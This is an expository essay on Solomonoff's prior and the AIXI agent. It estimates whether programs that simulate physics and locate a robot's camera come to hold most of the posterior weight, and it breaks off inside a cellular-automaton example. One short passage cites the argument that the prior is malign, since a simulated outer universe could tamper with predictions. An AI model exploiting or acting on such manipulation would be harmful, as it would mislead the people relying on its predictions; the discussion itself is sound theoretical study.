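# What Solomonoff's Prior Predicts about a Physical World, and What Follows for AIXI

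## How Solomonoff's prior and AIXI work

Solomonoff's prior assigns a probability to every finite string of symbols before any data arrive. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964 as a general method for predicting how a sequence continues. The method weights every computer program, favouring shorter ones, discards the programs whose output contradicts the data, and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an agent that applies the same method to environments and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can carry out either calculation in full, so researchers treat both as ideals.

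The theory deals with strings, and physical things enter it only through the strings that sensors produce. Suppose the string comes from a camera. One kind of program that reproduces it, a physics-with-location program, simulates a lawful world, locates the camera in it, and prints what the camera would register there. Another kind, a local model, uses only regularities in the images. According to a widely discussed conjecture, physics-with-location programs end up with most of the weight. Whether they do depends on the exact definitions, so those come first.

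*On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) introduces the problem with the sequence 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, which fits the digits of both π and 355/113. Both continue with 2 and first differ at the eighth digit, which is 6 for π and 9 for 355/113. Until then, no observation favours either, so a predictor needs a way to divide its confidence between them. Epicurus's principle is to keep every explanation that fits, and Occam's razor is to prefer the simplest. Solomonoff's prior combines the two by keeping every explanation that fits and giving more weight to simpler ones, meaning those with shorter programs.

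### Programs and their weights

Solomonoff's prior is defined using a fixed computer, called the reference machine. It has an input tape that it reads in one direction only, an output tape on which it can write but not erase, and a work tape for intermediate computation. The machine is universal: for any other machine of this type, there is a piece of code that, when placed at the front of the input, makes the reference machine behave exactly like that other machine. Suppose a fair coin toss determines each bit on the input tape. The probability that the tape begins with a particular program of n bits is $2^{-n}$, because all n tosses must match the program's bits. This probability is the program's weight. A program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of its weight.

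The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record prints it. The definition extends to anything a program can specify, including a source of data that works partly by chance. For such a source μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that specifies its probabilities. Changing the reference machine changes K by at most a constant, though the constant can be large.

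A toy case shows the weights at work. Imagine a reference machine on which only three programs print anything at all.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output | Share before any data | Share after 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 forever | 78% | 0 |
| Alternation | 5 bits | 1/32 | 01 repeated forever | 20% | 89% |
| Switch | 8 bits | 1/256 | 0101, then 1 forever | 2% | 11% |

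The second symbol eliminates Zeros. Alternation and Switch have weights of 1/32 and 1/256, a ratio of 8 to 1, so after 0101 the posterior gives them 8/9 and 1/9, and the next symbol is 0 with probability 8/9. The ratio was the same before the first symbol and stays the same until one of the two programs gets a symbol wrong. In general, data can eliminate a deterministic program, but the relative weights of two such programs that have both reproduced the data so far depend only on their lengths.

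Programs can model chance by continuing to read coin tosses from the input tape while they run. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, call such programs samplers. The simplest sampler copies its input to its output. If its code takes 6 bits on the toy machine, it needs 10 bits in all to print 0101, which gives it a weight of 1/1,024, and each further symbol halves that weight. On twenty symbols of alternating data, the copier has a weight of $2^{-26}$ against $2^{-5}$ for Alternation, a disadvantage of about two million to one. Twenty real coin tosses would almost certainly rule out Alternation but not the copier. Every program that fits a long noisy record therefore needs many bits, and the programs' weights differ according to how much of the record each can produce without reading it from the tape.

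### Two definitions of the prior

Solomonoff's prior M gives a string x the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is the reference machine, ℓ(p) is the length of p, and the star stands for any continuation. Each p in the sum ends with the last bit the machine has read when it writes the last symbol of x, so the sum counts no stretch of tape twice. Given the data x, the posterior probability that the symbol a comes next is M(xa)/M(x).

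M is a semimeasure, which is slightly weaker than a probability distribution because the probabilities of a string's possible continuations may add up to less than the probability of the string itself. Some programs print x and then keep running without printing anything more, so M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x).

The second definition starts from distributions instead of programs. Take every semimeasure ν that is lower semicomputable, which means that some program can approach its values from below, perhaps without ever knowing how close it has come. Then form the weighted average

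$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) explains Leonid Levin's technical reason for proposing this wide class. Because of the halting problem, no program can list all the computable probability distributions and nothing else. But a program can list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, so the average over them also belongs to the class.

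The two definitions are nearly equivalent. Every program that makes the reference machine print something consists of a code for some machine followed by an input for that machine. If we group the terms of M by the machine they name, each group adds up to a weight, fixed by the length of the machine's code, times the probability that this machine prints x when it reads coin tosses. Every lower semicomputable semimeasure arises from some machine in this way, so the regrouped sum is a weighted average of the second kind. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) proves the converse as well, so the two constructions produce exactly the same set of priors. The only exception is the empty string, to which M gives probability 1 and any average of the second kind gives less.

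This is a result about sets of priors. For a fixed reference machine, M and the average with weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ agree only up to a constant factor. Since a prediction is a ratio of two such values, the two priors can differ noticeably on a single prediction.

The two forms are also not interchangeable for questions about what programs contain. The average has one term for each distribution, so a physical simulation and a local model that give the same probability to every string share one term, even though they are separate programs with separate weights in M.

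### Dominance and the error bound

All the terms in the average are positive or zero. Drop all but one of them and what remains is the property called dominance:

$$\xi(x)\;\ge\;2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)\quad\text{for every string }x\text{ and every }\nu\text{ in the class.}$$

For any given computable model, the prior assigns every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the model assigns it. The fraction depends on the model but not on the length of the string. Almost everything known about the prior's performance follows from this bound.

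Take first a source that produces a single definite sequence α. The probability that ξ gives to the first n symbols of α is the product of its successive predictions for those symbols. By dominance the product never falls below $2^{-K(\alpha)}$. Take logarithms, and the product becomes a sum: the negative logarithms of the predictions add up to at most K(α) ln 2, for any n. Finally, for any probability p, the shortfall 1 − p is no greater than −ln p. Hence

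$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1-\xi(\alpha_t\mid\alpha_1\ldots\alpha_{t-1})\bigr)\;\le\;K(\alpha)\ln 2 .$$

The left side sums, over all time, one minus the probability that the predictor assigned to the symbol that occurred. In the toy case, if Alternation is the truth and all other inputs count as silent, these terms are 0.84 for the first symbol, 0.78 for the second, 0.11 for the fifth and zero for all others, for a total of 1.73. Alternation has weight 1/32, so the upper limit is ln 32, or about 3.47.

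If the source is random, ξ should be compared with a predictor that knows the source's true probabilities μ. The same argument then applies to relative entropy, the expected logarithm of the ratio of μ's probability for the data to ξ's. By dominance, this is at most K(μ) ln 2 for data of any length. Relative entropy is a sum of one contribution per time step, and for a binary alphabet each contribution is at least twice the expected squared gap between the two predictions. The expected squared gaps therefore sum to at most K(μ) ln 2 / 2, as in Catt's statement of Solomonoff's theorem. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, this bound is about 347, however long the data run. The expected number of steps at which the prediction is off by more than a tenth is then below 35,000, which is few compared with the millions of bits a camera delivers each second.

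No other prior could do much better. Hutter shows that a rival prior specified by a short program can lower the limit on error by at most a constant, and that for most sources, errors in proportion to K(μ) are unavoidable.

The bound limits the total error but sets no time by which the errors must stop. A source can print zeros for a trillion steps and then begin on the digits of π, and the predictor will make some of its mistakes at the change. A construction that Wood and colleagues use for a different purpose shows why errors remain possible at every step. It puts an instruction in front of any program that fits the data: run the program until it has printed n symbols, then stop. This adds a constant number of bits plus K(n) to the program's length, so after n symbols the programs that stop right there have at least about a $2^{-K(n)}$ share of the weight, up to a constant factor. If the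 instruction is to print the wrong symbol next instead of stopping, the same reasoning gives a lower bound on the probability of a wrong prediction at that step. K(n) is small for a number like $2^{40}$ and larger for most of its neighbours, so the predictor continues to assign slightly more probability to a break at round numbers than elsewhere. These lower bounds are small and have a finite sum, but none of them is zero.

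The length of any program for the source is an upper limit on K(μ) and so also limits the total error, but nobody can work out how much of that error is still to come.

The bound also doesn't specify which programs hold the posterior weight, and its derivation doesn't depend on this. Hutter says explicitly that the aim in this setting is to predict the next symbol well, not to identify the true environment. If the data come from a camera in a physical world that a program can simulate, then K(μ) is at most the length of the shortest program that specifies the world, the camera's place and the way the images form, and the total error stays within the corresponding limit. This would remain true even if a local model held 99.9% of the posterior, provided that the local model predicted well.

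### AIXI's action rule

A predictor only watches, whereas an agent acts and has to reckon with the effects. In each cycle k, AIXI takes an action $a_k$ and receives a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a number $r_k$, the reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

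The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's prior, except that the program q is now an environment that takes the agent's actions as input. Given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, the sum adds up the weights of all environments that would produce the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. The percepts up to cycle k − 1 are already known, so AIXI learns by excluding from the sum every environment that would have responded differently to its past actions. The percept in any cycle may depend on that cycle's action and earlier ones, but not on later ones.

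The term before this is the total reward from now to cycle m, the horizon, which is what AIXI maximises. The alternating "max" and "Σ" operators describe how AIXI plans. It considers each action, averages over the percepts that might follow, considers the best next action for each percept, and so on up to the horizon, much as a chess program alternates between its own moves and its opponent's.

An example with two environments and two levers shows what the alternation does. One environment is 3 bits long and the other 5, so their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1. In both, the left lever always gives a reward of 1/2. The right lever gives 0 in the shorter environment and 1 in the longer. For a single pull, the right lever has an expected reward of only 1/5, so the left is better. With n pulls remaining, however, AIXI can try the right lever once. With probability 1/5 it gives 1, and AIXI keeps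 pulling it for a total of n. With probability 4/5 it gives 0, and AIXI switches to the left lever for a total of (n − 1)/2. The expected total is 0.6n − 0.4, which is more than the n/2 from always pulling the left lever when n exceeds 4. AIXI therefore explores without a separate instruction to do so, but only when exploring raises its expected total reward. With three pulls remaining, it never tries the right lever, and the weights stay at 4 to 1. The error bound covers only percepts that follow the actions AIXI actually takes, so it doesn't cover predictions about the right lever in that case.

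Two features of the rule will matter for a robot. First, the environment programs receive the actions as input and do not need to predict them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating the player. Second, the reward is part of the percept, so an environment program must print the right rewards along with the right observations, but it may do so by any mechanism.

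The fixed horizon m is a simplification. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) treats it as one case of discounting, in which later rewards count for less on a fixed schedule. The paper also proves that AIXI is further from computable than Hutter had thought.

### What the conjecture about physics asserts

The conjecture can now take an exact form. Let x be the data so far and P the set of physics-with-location programs. Their share of the posterior is

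$$\frac{\sum_{p\in P,\;U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}}{M(x)},$$

and the conjecture asserts that this fraction is close to 1 when x comes from a sensor in a world like ours. For AIXI the same fraction applies, with environments in place of programs and the record of actions as their input.

The claim that most of the weight goes to programs that simulate physics and locate the data within the simulation can only be about the posterior. Before any data arrive, the shortest programs have the most weight, and they print nothing, zeros, or some other simple pattern. If a simulator of physics takes 1,000 bits to write down, all the programs that begin with it have a combined weight of at most $2^{-1000}$. A few symbols of data are not enough to change this. After 0101, a program that alternates 0 and 1 is still far shorter than any program that simulates a universe. The data have to be rich, meaning long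 and varied enough that the short pattern programs have either failed or fallen back on copying most of the record from the tape, while still reflecting the regularities of the surrounding world. How rich depends on how many bits the physics programs need, including the bits for location, and how many bits of the record they save.

How the weight divides between a physical simulation and a local model doesn't affect any prediction if both programs give the same probability to every continuation. For the division not to matter to AIXI, they must also agree about every sequence of actions it might consider, including actions it has never tried. That condition is much stricter, and two programs can match perfectly on the record and still fail it.

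Dominance does not prove the conjecture, though it can look like a proof, partly because "dominates" in ordinary English means something close to "holds the majority". The prior dominates the best physical simulation of the camera's surroundings, but it also dominates every local model and the program that prints zeros, and these cannot all hold most of the weight. In the toy case, the prior always gives a string at least 1/256 of the probability that Switch gives it. That inequality was true when Switch had 2% of the weight and when it had 11%, and it remains true if the fifth symbol is 0 and Switch has none.

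Dominance gives a lower bound on M(x). Showing that physics-with-location programs hold most of the weight also requires an upper bound on the weight of all other programs that fit the data, which neither dominance nor the error bound provides. Finding one requires comparing the bits needed for the laws, starting conditions, location and read-out rule that turns physical states into observations with the bits needed for the shortest local models. Both kinds of program need bits from the tape for chance events. However, tosses that affect only things outside the camera's view don't reduce the simulation's total weight, because every outcome gives a program that fits x and the weights of these programs add up. A program 20 bits shorter than a single competitor has about a million times its weight, but against a million such competitors it has only about half the total.

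## A robot's camera: what the shortest accurate program contains

A wheeled robot drives around an office building with its camera recording. Let x be the stream of bits the camera produces, starting when it is turned on. The comparison begins by counting the bits that a physics-with-location program needs to reproduce x. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, worked out much of this count. He wanted a criterion for judging theories of the whole universe, and he used a video camera, possibly mounted on a robot, to avoid modeling a human observer.

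Hutter argues that a theory of the whole universe is useless for prediction unless it also specifies the observer's location. A complete theory therefore has five parts: initial conditions, a rule for how the state evolves, the observer's location, random noise, and the observer's powers of perception. He formalises this with two programs. The first generates a string that encodes the universe across all of space and time. The second extracts the observations from that string, so it contains both the observer's location and the read-out rule. Of the pairs that reproduce the recorded observations, Hutter selects the one with the smallest combined length.

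If the laws leave something to chance, the account has one more item. Suppose the program, when it reads coin tosses, prints x with probability P(x). The total is then

$$\ell(\text{laws and initial conditions})+\ell(\text{location})+\ell(\text{read-out rule})+\log_2\frac{1}{P(x)}.$$

All programs that begin with this code and continue with tosses that lead to x have a combined weight, in Solomonoff's prior M, of two to the power of minus this total. The last item, the program's loss, grows with the length of the record, while the other items count only once.

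### Laws, initial conditions and location

The laws of physics can probably be written as a short program. Hutter estimates that the standard model of particle physics together with gravity would take about ten pages of code, or 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits), including some 20 constants that physicists have to measure. He conjectures that the shortest program might need only 16,000 bits. Both figures are rules of thumb, and Hutter notes that the axioms of the combined theory are likely inconsistent. Chemistry, weather and office furniture add nothing to the length of the laws, because they follow from the laws, the initial state and chance.

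The initial state may also have a short description. Cosmologists usually describe the early universe as almost uniform, with small random fluctuations whose statistics are the same in every place and direction. A single function of distance captures those statistics. In *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, Tegmark (1996) assumes that the true state at some early time was about as simple as this statistical description, although he doesn't claim to have shown it.

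An extreme case from Hutter's paper shows most clearly why a program's length should include the bits needed to locate the camera's record. Suppose the universe consists of the binary numbers written one after another, starting with 1, 10, 11, 100, 101. A very short program generates it, and because it contains every finite string, it contains the camera's record. But finding the record takes an address about as long as the record itself, so the program and address together amount to a stored copy of the data.

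In a universe like ours, a short address is enough to locate a person or a camera. Hutter sorts the stars by the date they formed. If about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, specifying the Sun's place in the list takes 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and one person among seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111 bits. A camera would take about as many bits as a person. But the program also needs code to identify stars, planets and cameras in the raw state of the simulated world, and that code could be much longer than 111 bits.

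Plain coordinates avoid this. As an illustration, divide the whole history of the observable universe into cells one Planck length wide and one Planck time long, the scale at which current physical theories are expected to fail. The observable universe today has room for about 10¹⁸⁵ such cubes, and about 10⁶¹ Planck times have passed since the Big Bang. The product is about 10²⁴⁶ cells, and

$$\log_2 10^{246}\approx 246\times 3.322\approx 817 .$$

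So about 817 bits are enough to specify any one cell. Specifying the camera's orientation by three angles, each to a thousandth of a degree, takes fewer than 60 more bits. Nobody knows whether space really comes in cells, but the answer hardly depends on it, because the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the number of cells. A universe 10¹⁰⁰ times larger would add 332 bits.

The 817-bit figure assumes that the simulation has already produced a history with the robot in it. When the laws involve chance, most runs may contain no robot at the chosen cell, or anywhere else. If one run in a thousand contains such a camera somewhere, the program needs about 10 bits beyond the 817, and if only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ does, it needs about 1,000 more. How rare robots are among the histories the laws permit is an open question, and their rarity could affect the program's length more than the size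 of the universe does.

### Chance

Tegmark's argument for a simple universe depends on a reading of quantum mechanics in which the wave function never collapses and all outcomes exist in separate branches. The whole collection of branches then has a short description, but a single branch does not. He compares this with the numbers between 0 and 1. A short program can list every finite string of digits that such a number can start with, while a typical number in that range has infinitely many patternless digits and no finite description.

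A camera records one branch. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, a reply to Tegmark, asks whether physics deals with the information in the whole collection of branches or with the information someone perceives in a single branch. For Solomonoff's prior, the information in the single branch counts, because the program has to print x and must therefore include the bits that distinguish the branches in which the camera records x from the others. The total is the same whether we count those bits as part of the location or as coin tosses.

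Some of these bits describe accidents of history that the camera eventually records, such as the layout of the building and the language on its signs. Others describe image noise from random variation in the number of photons that reach a pixel. Neither kind puts the physics program at an obvious disadvantage, because a local model has to encode the same information.

This would change if the noise were not truly random. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber describes a universe in which a short pseudorandom generator produces all the apparent randomness, so the whole history has a short description. He argues that quantum physics doesn't rule this out for our own universe. The right physics program would then predict the grain in every image. A local model could hardly do so, because determining which of the generator's outputs affect this sensor would require tracking how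 the rest of the universe uses them. The conjecture about physics would be much easier to defend in such a universe, but there is no evidence that we live in one.

### The read-out rule

The laws and the location together may take fewer than 20,000 bits. The length of the read-out rule is harder to estimate because it depends on where the program reads. If the program reads the light arriving at the lens, it must separately model the lens, the colour filters, the sensor's response and the software that compresses the images. If it reads the cable that carries the finished data, the simulation has already computed their effects, since the lens and the chip are physical objects in it. The rule then only has to sample the voltage at the right moments and print 1 when it is high and 0 when it is low.

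Even this short version has to define a voltage in terms of whatever the fundamental state is, perhaps a wave function. It also has to track the cable, which moves with the robot, because a fixed address would soon point to empty air. Correcting the address at every frame, with 100 bits per correction and 30 frames per second, would add 3,000 bits to the program for each second the robot moved. A rule for following the cable through the simulated world might take 10,000 bits, and the corrections would exceed that total in under four seconds.

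In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu considers the similar task of predicting what a person types. Xu expects that picking out the typing from a simulated universe would be very complicated. For a sensor with a digital output, the read-out rule might take a few thousand bits or a few million. No one has written it, so every estimate of the physics program's total length is uncertain by at least that much. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of agents, objects to giving each bit of the read-out rule the same weight as each bit of the laws.

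### Why a universe can be cheaper than a room

A program that simulates 13.8 billion years of cosmic history to predict one camera seems absurdly wasteful. But the number of steps a program runs has no effect on its weight. A loop that runs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times is shorter to write down than one that runs for some particular, patternless number of steps 300 digits long. (A predictor with limited running time could not be so generous.)

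Xu lists four programs that predict a person's typing:

1. Simulate the person and the immediate surroundings.
2. Simulate the whole Earth and see what that person types.
3. Simulate the universe from its beginning and see what that person types.
4. Simulate a different universe that has reason to simulate ours, and output what the person types in that inner simulation.

He thinks simulating the universe probably takes less code than simulating the Earth or a part of it, because the universe began in a simpler state than the Earth is in now. But finding the person is easier in the small simulation, which starts from the person. On balance, he thinks the third program could be the shortest. The fourth raises a separate problem, because the inhabitants of the outer universe might tamper with the output.

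Tegmark explains why a whole can be simpler than its parts. The Mandelbrot set, an intricate fractal, comes from repeating the formula z² + c, and a program of a few lines can draw all of it. Similarly, a program that simulates gravity can turn an almost uniform gas into galaxies and planets without extra code. A program that starts with the finished Earth has to describe it directly, and even one bit per atom would take about 10⁵⁰ bits.

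That figure overstates the advantage, because a simulation of the Earth can draw its atoms at random from a statistical recipe instead of listing them, just as the universe program draws its chance events. Only the details that show up in x have to be right. But the recipe for a present-day Earth has to cover forests, cities, languages and office furniture with realistic frequencies, while the universe program gets all of these from physics and evolution. The universe program is therefore plausibly shorter than an equally accurate Earth program, but this is an informal argument rather than a calculation.

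For the robot, the candidates compare as follows.

| Program | What the code has to contain | Loss on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Stored copy | The entire record so far | About one bit per bit |
| Local model | Regularities in the images | Depends on what it misses |
| Simulated room | Laws, a recipe for the room, a short read-out rule | Low until something enters or the robot leaves |
| Simulated Earth | Laws, a recipe for the planet and for what reaches it from space, location, read-out rule | Very low |
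| Simulated universe | Laws, a simple initial state, location, read-out rule | Only what is due to chance |

The stored copy is competitive only for a short stretch of video. Suppose the physics program takes 100,000 bits of code plus 0.3 bits for each bit of video. The stored copy needs almost no code but takes a full bit for each bit of video, so it becomes longer than the physics program after about 143,000 bits. That is 18 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. Local models stay competitive for much longer.

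### When the physics program overtakes a local model

Let the physics program have length $L_P$ and an average loss of $h_P$ per observed bit, and let a shorter local model have length $L_L$ and a higher average loss $h_L$. After n observed bits, the weight of the physics program, including its chance bits, is 2 to the power of minus $(L_P + h_P n)$, and the local model's is 2 to the power of minus $(L_L + h_L n)$. The two are equal when

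$$n=\frac{L_P-L_L}{h_L-h_P}.$$

The numerator is the physics program's extra length, and the denominator is the local model's extra loss per observed bit. Hutter's simplest example of this trade-off is a record containing the binary digits of π. A fair-coin model is very short but loses one bit per digit, while a program for π is longer and loses nothing. If the π program is 200 bits longer, its length plus loss is lower after 200 digits.

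For the camera, suppose that the physics program takes 100,000 bits and the local model 10,000, and that the local model loses an extra 0.01 bits per bit. An extra loss of that size is very small. A model has it if it gives a probability of 0.993 to each bit that the physics program predicts with certainty. Then

$$n=\frac{100{,}000-10{,}000}{0.01}=9{,}000{,}000 .$$

A camera that sends ten million bits per second delivers this much data in less than a second. The odds also reverse abruptly. They are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the local model a thousand bits before the crossing, and about 1,000 to 1 against it a thousand bits after.

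Suppose that 16,000 of the program's 100,000 bits encode the laws and initial state, following Hutter's lower guess, 1,000 encode the location, and the remaining 83,000 encode the read-out rule. If the read-out rule were ten times longer, the program would have 847,000 bits and would take the lead after 83.7 million bits, or about eight seconds of video, instead of 9 million. If only the location description were ten times longer, the program would take the lead after 9.9 million bits.

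The extra loss matters at least as much as the read-out rule. If the extra loss is a millionth of a bit per bit, the crossing in the original example moves to 90 billion bits, or two and a half hours of video. If it is zero, the physics program never catches up. In Schmidhuber's pseudorandom universe the extra loss would be large, because the local model would incur loss on all the image noise that the physics program predicts. At 0.2 bits per bit, even the program with the long read-out rule would lead after about 4.2 million bits.

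### Better local models and hybrids

The calculation compares the physics program with one local model, but the prior contains all local models, and some are longer and more accurate than others. As data accumulates, different models can have the lowest sum of code length and extra loss. The next table gives this sum for three invented local models and for the 100,000-bit physics program.

| Program | Code, in bits | Extra loss per bit | Total after 1 million bits | After 10 million | After 100 million |
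|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple local model | 10,000 | 0.01 | 20,000 | 110,000 | 1,010,000 |
| Detailed local model | 50,000 | 0.001 | 51,000 | 60,000 | 150,000 |
| Very detailed local model | 95,000 | 0.0001 | 95,100 | 96,000 | 105,000 |
| Physics program | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The physics program overtakes the simple model after 9 million bits, but by then the detailed model is ahead of both, and it keeps the lead until 50 million bits. A 99,000-bit local model with no extra loss would forever keep a weight 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times that of the physics program.

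So the conjecture requires that no local model be both shorter than the physics program and almost as accurate. The best reason to believe this is the variety of what a camera sees. Rain on a window, a swinging door, a reflection in a coffee cup and a person on the stairs all follow from the same laws, but a local model needs separate code for each. Hutter similarly argues that scientific theories share so much of their basis that a program unifying two of them is nearly always shorter than the two separate programs together.

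A local model can also save code by starting with a short learning rule and adjusting its parameters as the images arrive. But learning the parameters adds bits too. For smooth statistical models, Hutter gives the addition per parameter as about half the logarithm of the number of observations, plus a constant. After a billion bits, that is about 15 bits per parameter. A model with a thousand parameters would need only about 15,000 extra bits, much less than the 90,000 that separate the simple local model from the physics program, but a model with ten million parameters would need 150 million.

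The answer therefore depends largely on whether an accurate local model needs closer to a thousand parameters or ten million. For varied video the larger number seems closer, which favours the physics program because it has only about 20 constants to fit. But some of the ten million parameters would describe accidental details, such as the colour of a carpet or the habits of the office staff. The physics program must specify those details too, so its advantage comes only from the parameters that the laws make unnecessary.

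A camera in a sealed, dark room gives the opposite result. Its record is noise with a steady average, which a few parameters can describe, so the physics program may never shorten the description by enough to offset the length of its own code. The same is true for a robot that always faces a blank wall.

Hybrid programs are the hardest rivals to assess. One could work like a video game, keeping a three-dimensional model of the objects near the robot, moving them by Newton's laws, and computing the images from the paths of light rays. It contains no atoms or galaxies, and because it builds its world around the camera, it needs almost no bits to specify the camera's location and has a short read-out rule. It makes wrong predictions when something depends on physics it leaves out, such as a flame or a rusting hinge. Even there, a short statistical rule for flames may reduce the loss to almost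 nothing.

Such a hybrid simulates a lawful world and reads off the data at one place in it, so under a loose definition it is a physics-with-location program whose laws are approximate. If it counts, the conjecture is much easier to believe, but it no longer implies that the posterior settles on the true laws or on a universe. If only simulations of fundamental physics count, hybrids are probably stronger candidates for counterexamples than pure models of pixels, because they capture what lets physics describe everyday scenes compactly and avoid most of the extra program length needed to locate the camera.

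Hybrids can also shorten the physics program. A full simulation could replace the exact rule for the camera's electronics with a crude read-out rule and a learned correction. This would lose a little accuracy but might save hundreds of thousands of bits. Hutter similarly adds a table of corrections to a theory that gets some of the data wrong. He also discusses a historical case of simple laws with a longer read-out. A model with the Sun at the centre needs an extra coordinate transformation to give positions as seen from the Earth. If this model and the Earth-centred one both fit the data perfectly, the Sun-centred model is better only if its simplicity saves more bits than the transformation adds.

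In *Law without law*, Müller (2019) approaches the conjecture from the opposite direction, taking the data of a single observer as basic. He lets a version of Solomonoff's prior determine what the observer sees next and asks when the observer will seem to live in an external world. For any computable source μ, the predictions converge to those of μ with probability at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$. When μ is simple, a short program generates its probabilities, and a "locator function" extracts the observer's data from the computation. Müller suggests that the observer will regard this computation as the outside world.

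The structure is the same as in a physics-with-location program, but the theorem gives weaker support than it appears to. It guarantees a probability of only $2^{-1000}$ for a source of 1,000 bits and, like dominance, sets no upper limit on the probability of the alternatives. Müller also allows the computation to take almost any form, so an efficient local model could serve as the outside world just as well as a particle simulation.

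### What happens in a room the robot has never seen

While the robot stays in familiar corridors, a physics program and a good local model give nearly the same predictions. Their predictions can differ when someone opens a door to a room the robot has never entered. Programs that simulate physics predict walls that meet at corners, shadows on the side away from the lamp, and objects that rest on something. They spread their probability over possible furniture, because the record doesn't determine what is in the room. A local model that has captured the geometry of images will predict much the same, but one that has captured only the look of particular corridors may predict another corridor.

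Part of the agreement doesn't depend on which programs hold the weight. Müller proves a theorem about regularities that a program can check, provided that any record that has passed the check so far can be continued so that it still passes. If such a regularity holds at every step, the predictor's probabilities that it will fail at the next step have a finite sum, so they approach zero. For example, if a program can check the images for loose objects hanging in mid-air and never finds any, the predictor will come to expect none in new rooms either.

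The theorem also applies to an awkward regularity, that loose objects fall until some distant time and rise afterwards. Before that time, this regularity has held without exception, and so has the simpler one, that loose objects always fall. But the limit on the total probability of failure is tighter for the simpler regularity, so the predictor normally favours it. This is a reason to expect ordinary behaviour in new rooms, but it doesn't guarantee it in any particular room.

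We can also bound the extra loss when a local model fails. Let w be the physics program's share of the posterior when the door opens. The predictor's total loss in the new room exceeds that of the physics program alone by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, by the same reasoning as for dominance. If the local model has 99.9% of the weight and the physics program has 0.1%, the bound is about 10 bits.

Even a very small share of the weight is enough for the physics program to take over quickly. Suppose the robot has recorded only one million bits when the door opens, and the simple local model is the physics program's only rival. The local model is then ahead by a factor of $2^{80{,}000}$, and the predictor's extra loss is at most about 80,000 bits. If the local model loses an extra half bit for every bit in the new room, the physics program overtakes it after 160,000 bits, which is less than a fiftieth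 of a second of video. In this example, which programs hold the weight makes very little practical difference to a predictor that only watches.

AIXI, however, has to choose before the new images arrive. Suppose the robot comes to the top of a staircase for the first time. The physics program predicts that driving on will wreck the robot, at a cost of 1,000 units of reward, while the local model predicts more floor and a gain of 1 unit. Staying put gives 0. With a share of w for the physics program and the rest for the local model, driving on has an expected reward of

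$$(1-w)\cdot 1-w\cdot 1000=1-1001\,w .$$

AIXI keeps driving if w is below about 0.1%. New observations would correct the posterior within a fraction of a second, but by then the robot would already be falling.

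## A world of tiles: simpler laws or a simpler read-out

In the worked example of the camera, the read-out rule took up 83,000 of the physics program's 100,000 bits. A program can often shorten that part by simulating a slightly different world, one whose states lie closer to the data. Rob Bensinger devised an example small enough to show the whole trade. It concerns an imaginary agent called Cai, whose data are a string of colours (cyan, yellow and magenta):

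CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

Cai has to predict what comes next. Two hypotheses fit the string, and both place Cai in a cellular automaton, a grid whose tiles all change colour simultaneously under fixed local laws. The grid is three tiles by three, with nothing beyond its edges, and every tile is white, grey or black. Cai is the black tile in the middle. Only tiles that share an edge affect each other, so Cai's data can come only from its four neighbours. Each group of four in the string gives the colours of the southern, western, northern and eastern neighbours, in that order.

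### The two hypotheses

Hypothesis A has a uniform read-out rule. On every side, black appears as cyan, white as yellow and grey as magenta. Its laws are more complicated:

- Grey and white tiles that touch exchange shades, except that a white tile with a white tile on one side and a grey one on the opposite side turns black.
- A black tile with white tiles on two opposite sides turns white, except that it stays black if it touches a third white tile.

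Hypothesis B's only law is that touching grey and white tiles exchange shades, and nothing else changes. Its read-out rule is the same as A's, with the added complication that a grey tile to the north appears as cyan, as if it were black.

"Exchange" is ambiguous when a grey tile touches two white ones. Here it means that every grey tile touching a white one turns white, and every white tile touching a grey one turns grey. With this definition, both hypotheses can start from the same grid and reproduce all sixteen colours. In the table, W, G and B are the shades, and the rows are listed from north to south, separated by slashes.

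| Step | Grid under A | Grid under B | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WWW / WBG / BBB | WWW / WBG / BBB | CYYM |
| 2 | WWG / WBW / BBB | WWG / WBW / BBB | CYYY |
| 3 | WBW / WBG / BBB | WGW / WBG / BBB | CYCM |
| 4 | WWG / WBW / BBB | GWG / WBW / BBB | CYYY |
| 5 | WBW / WBG / BBB | WGW / GBG / BBB | A: CYCM, B: CMCM |

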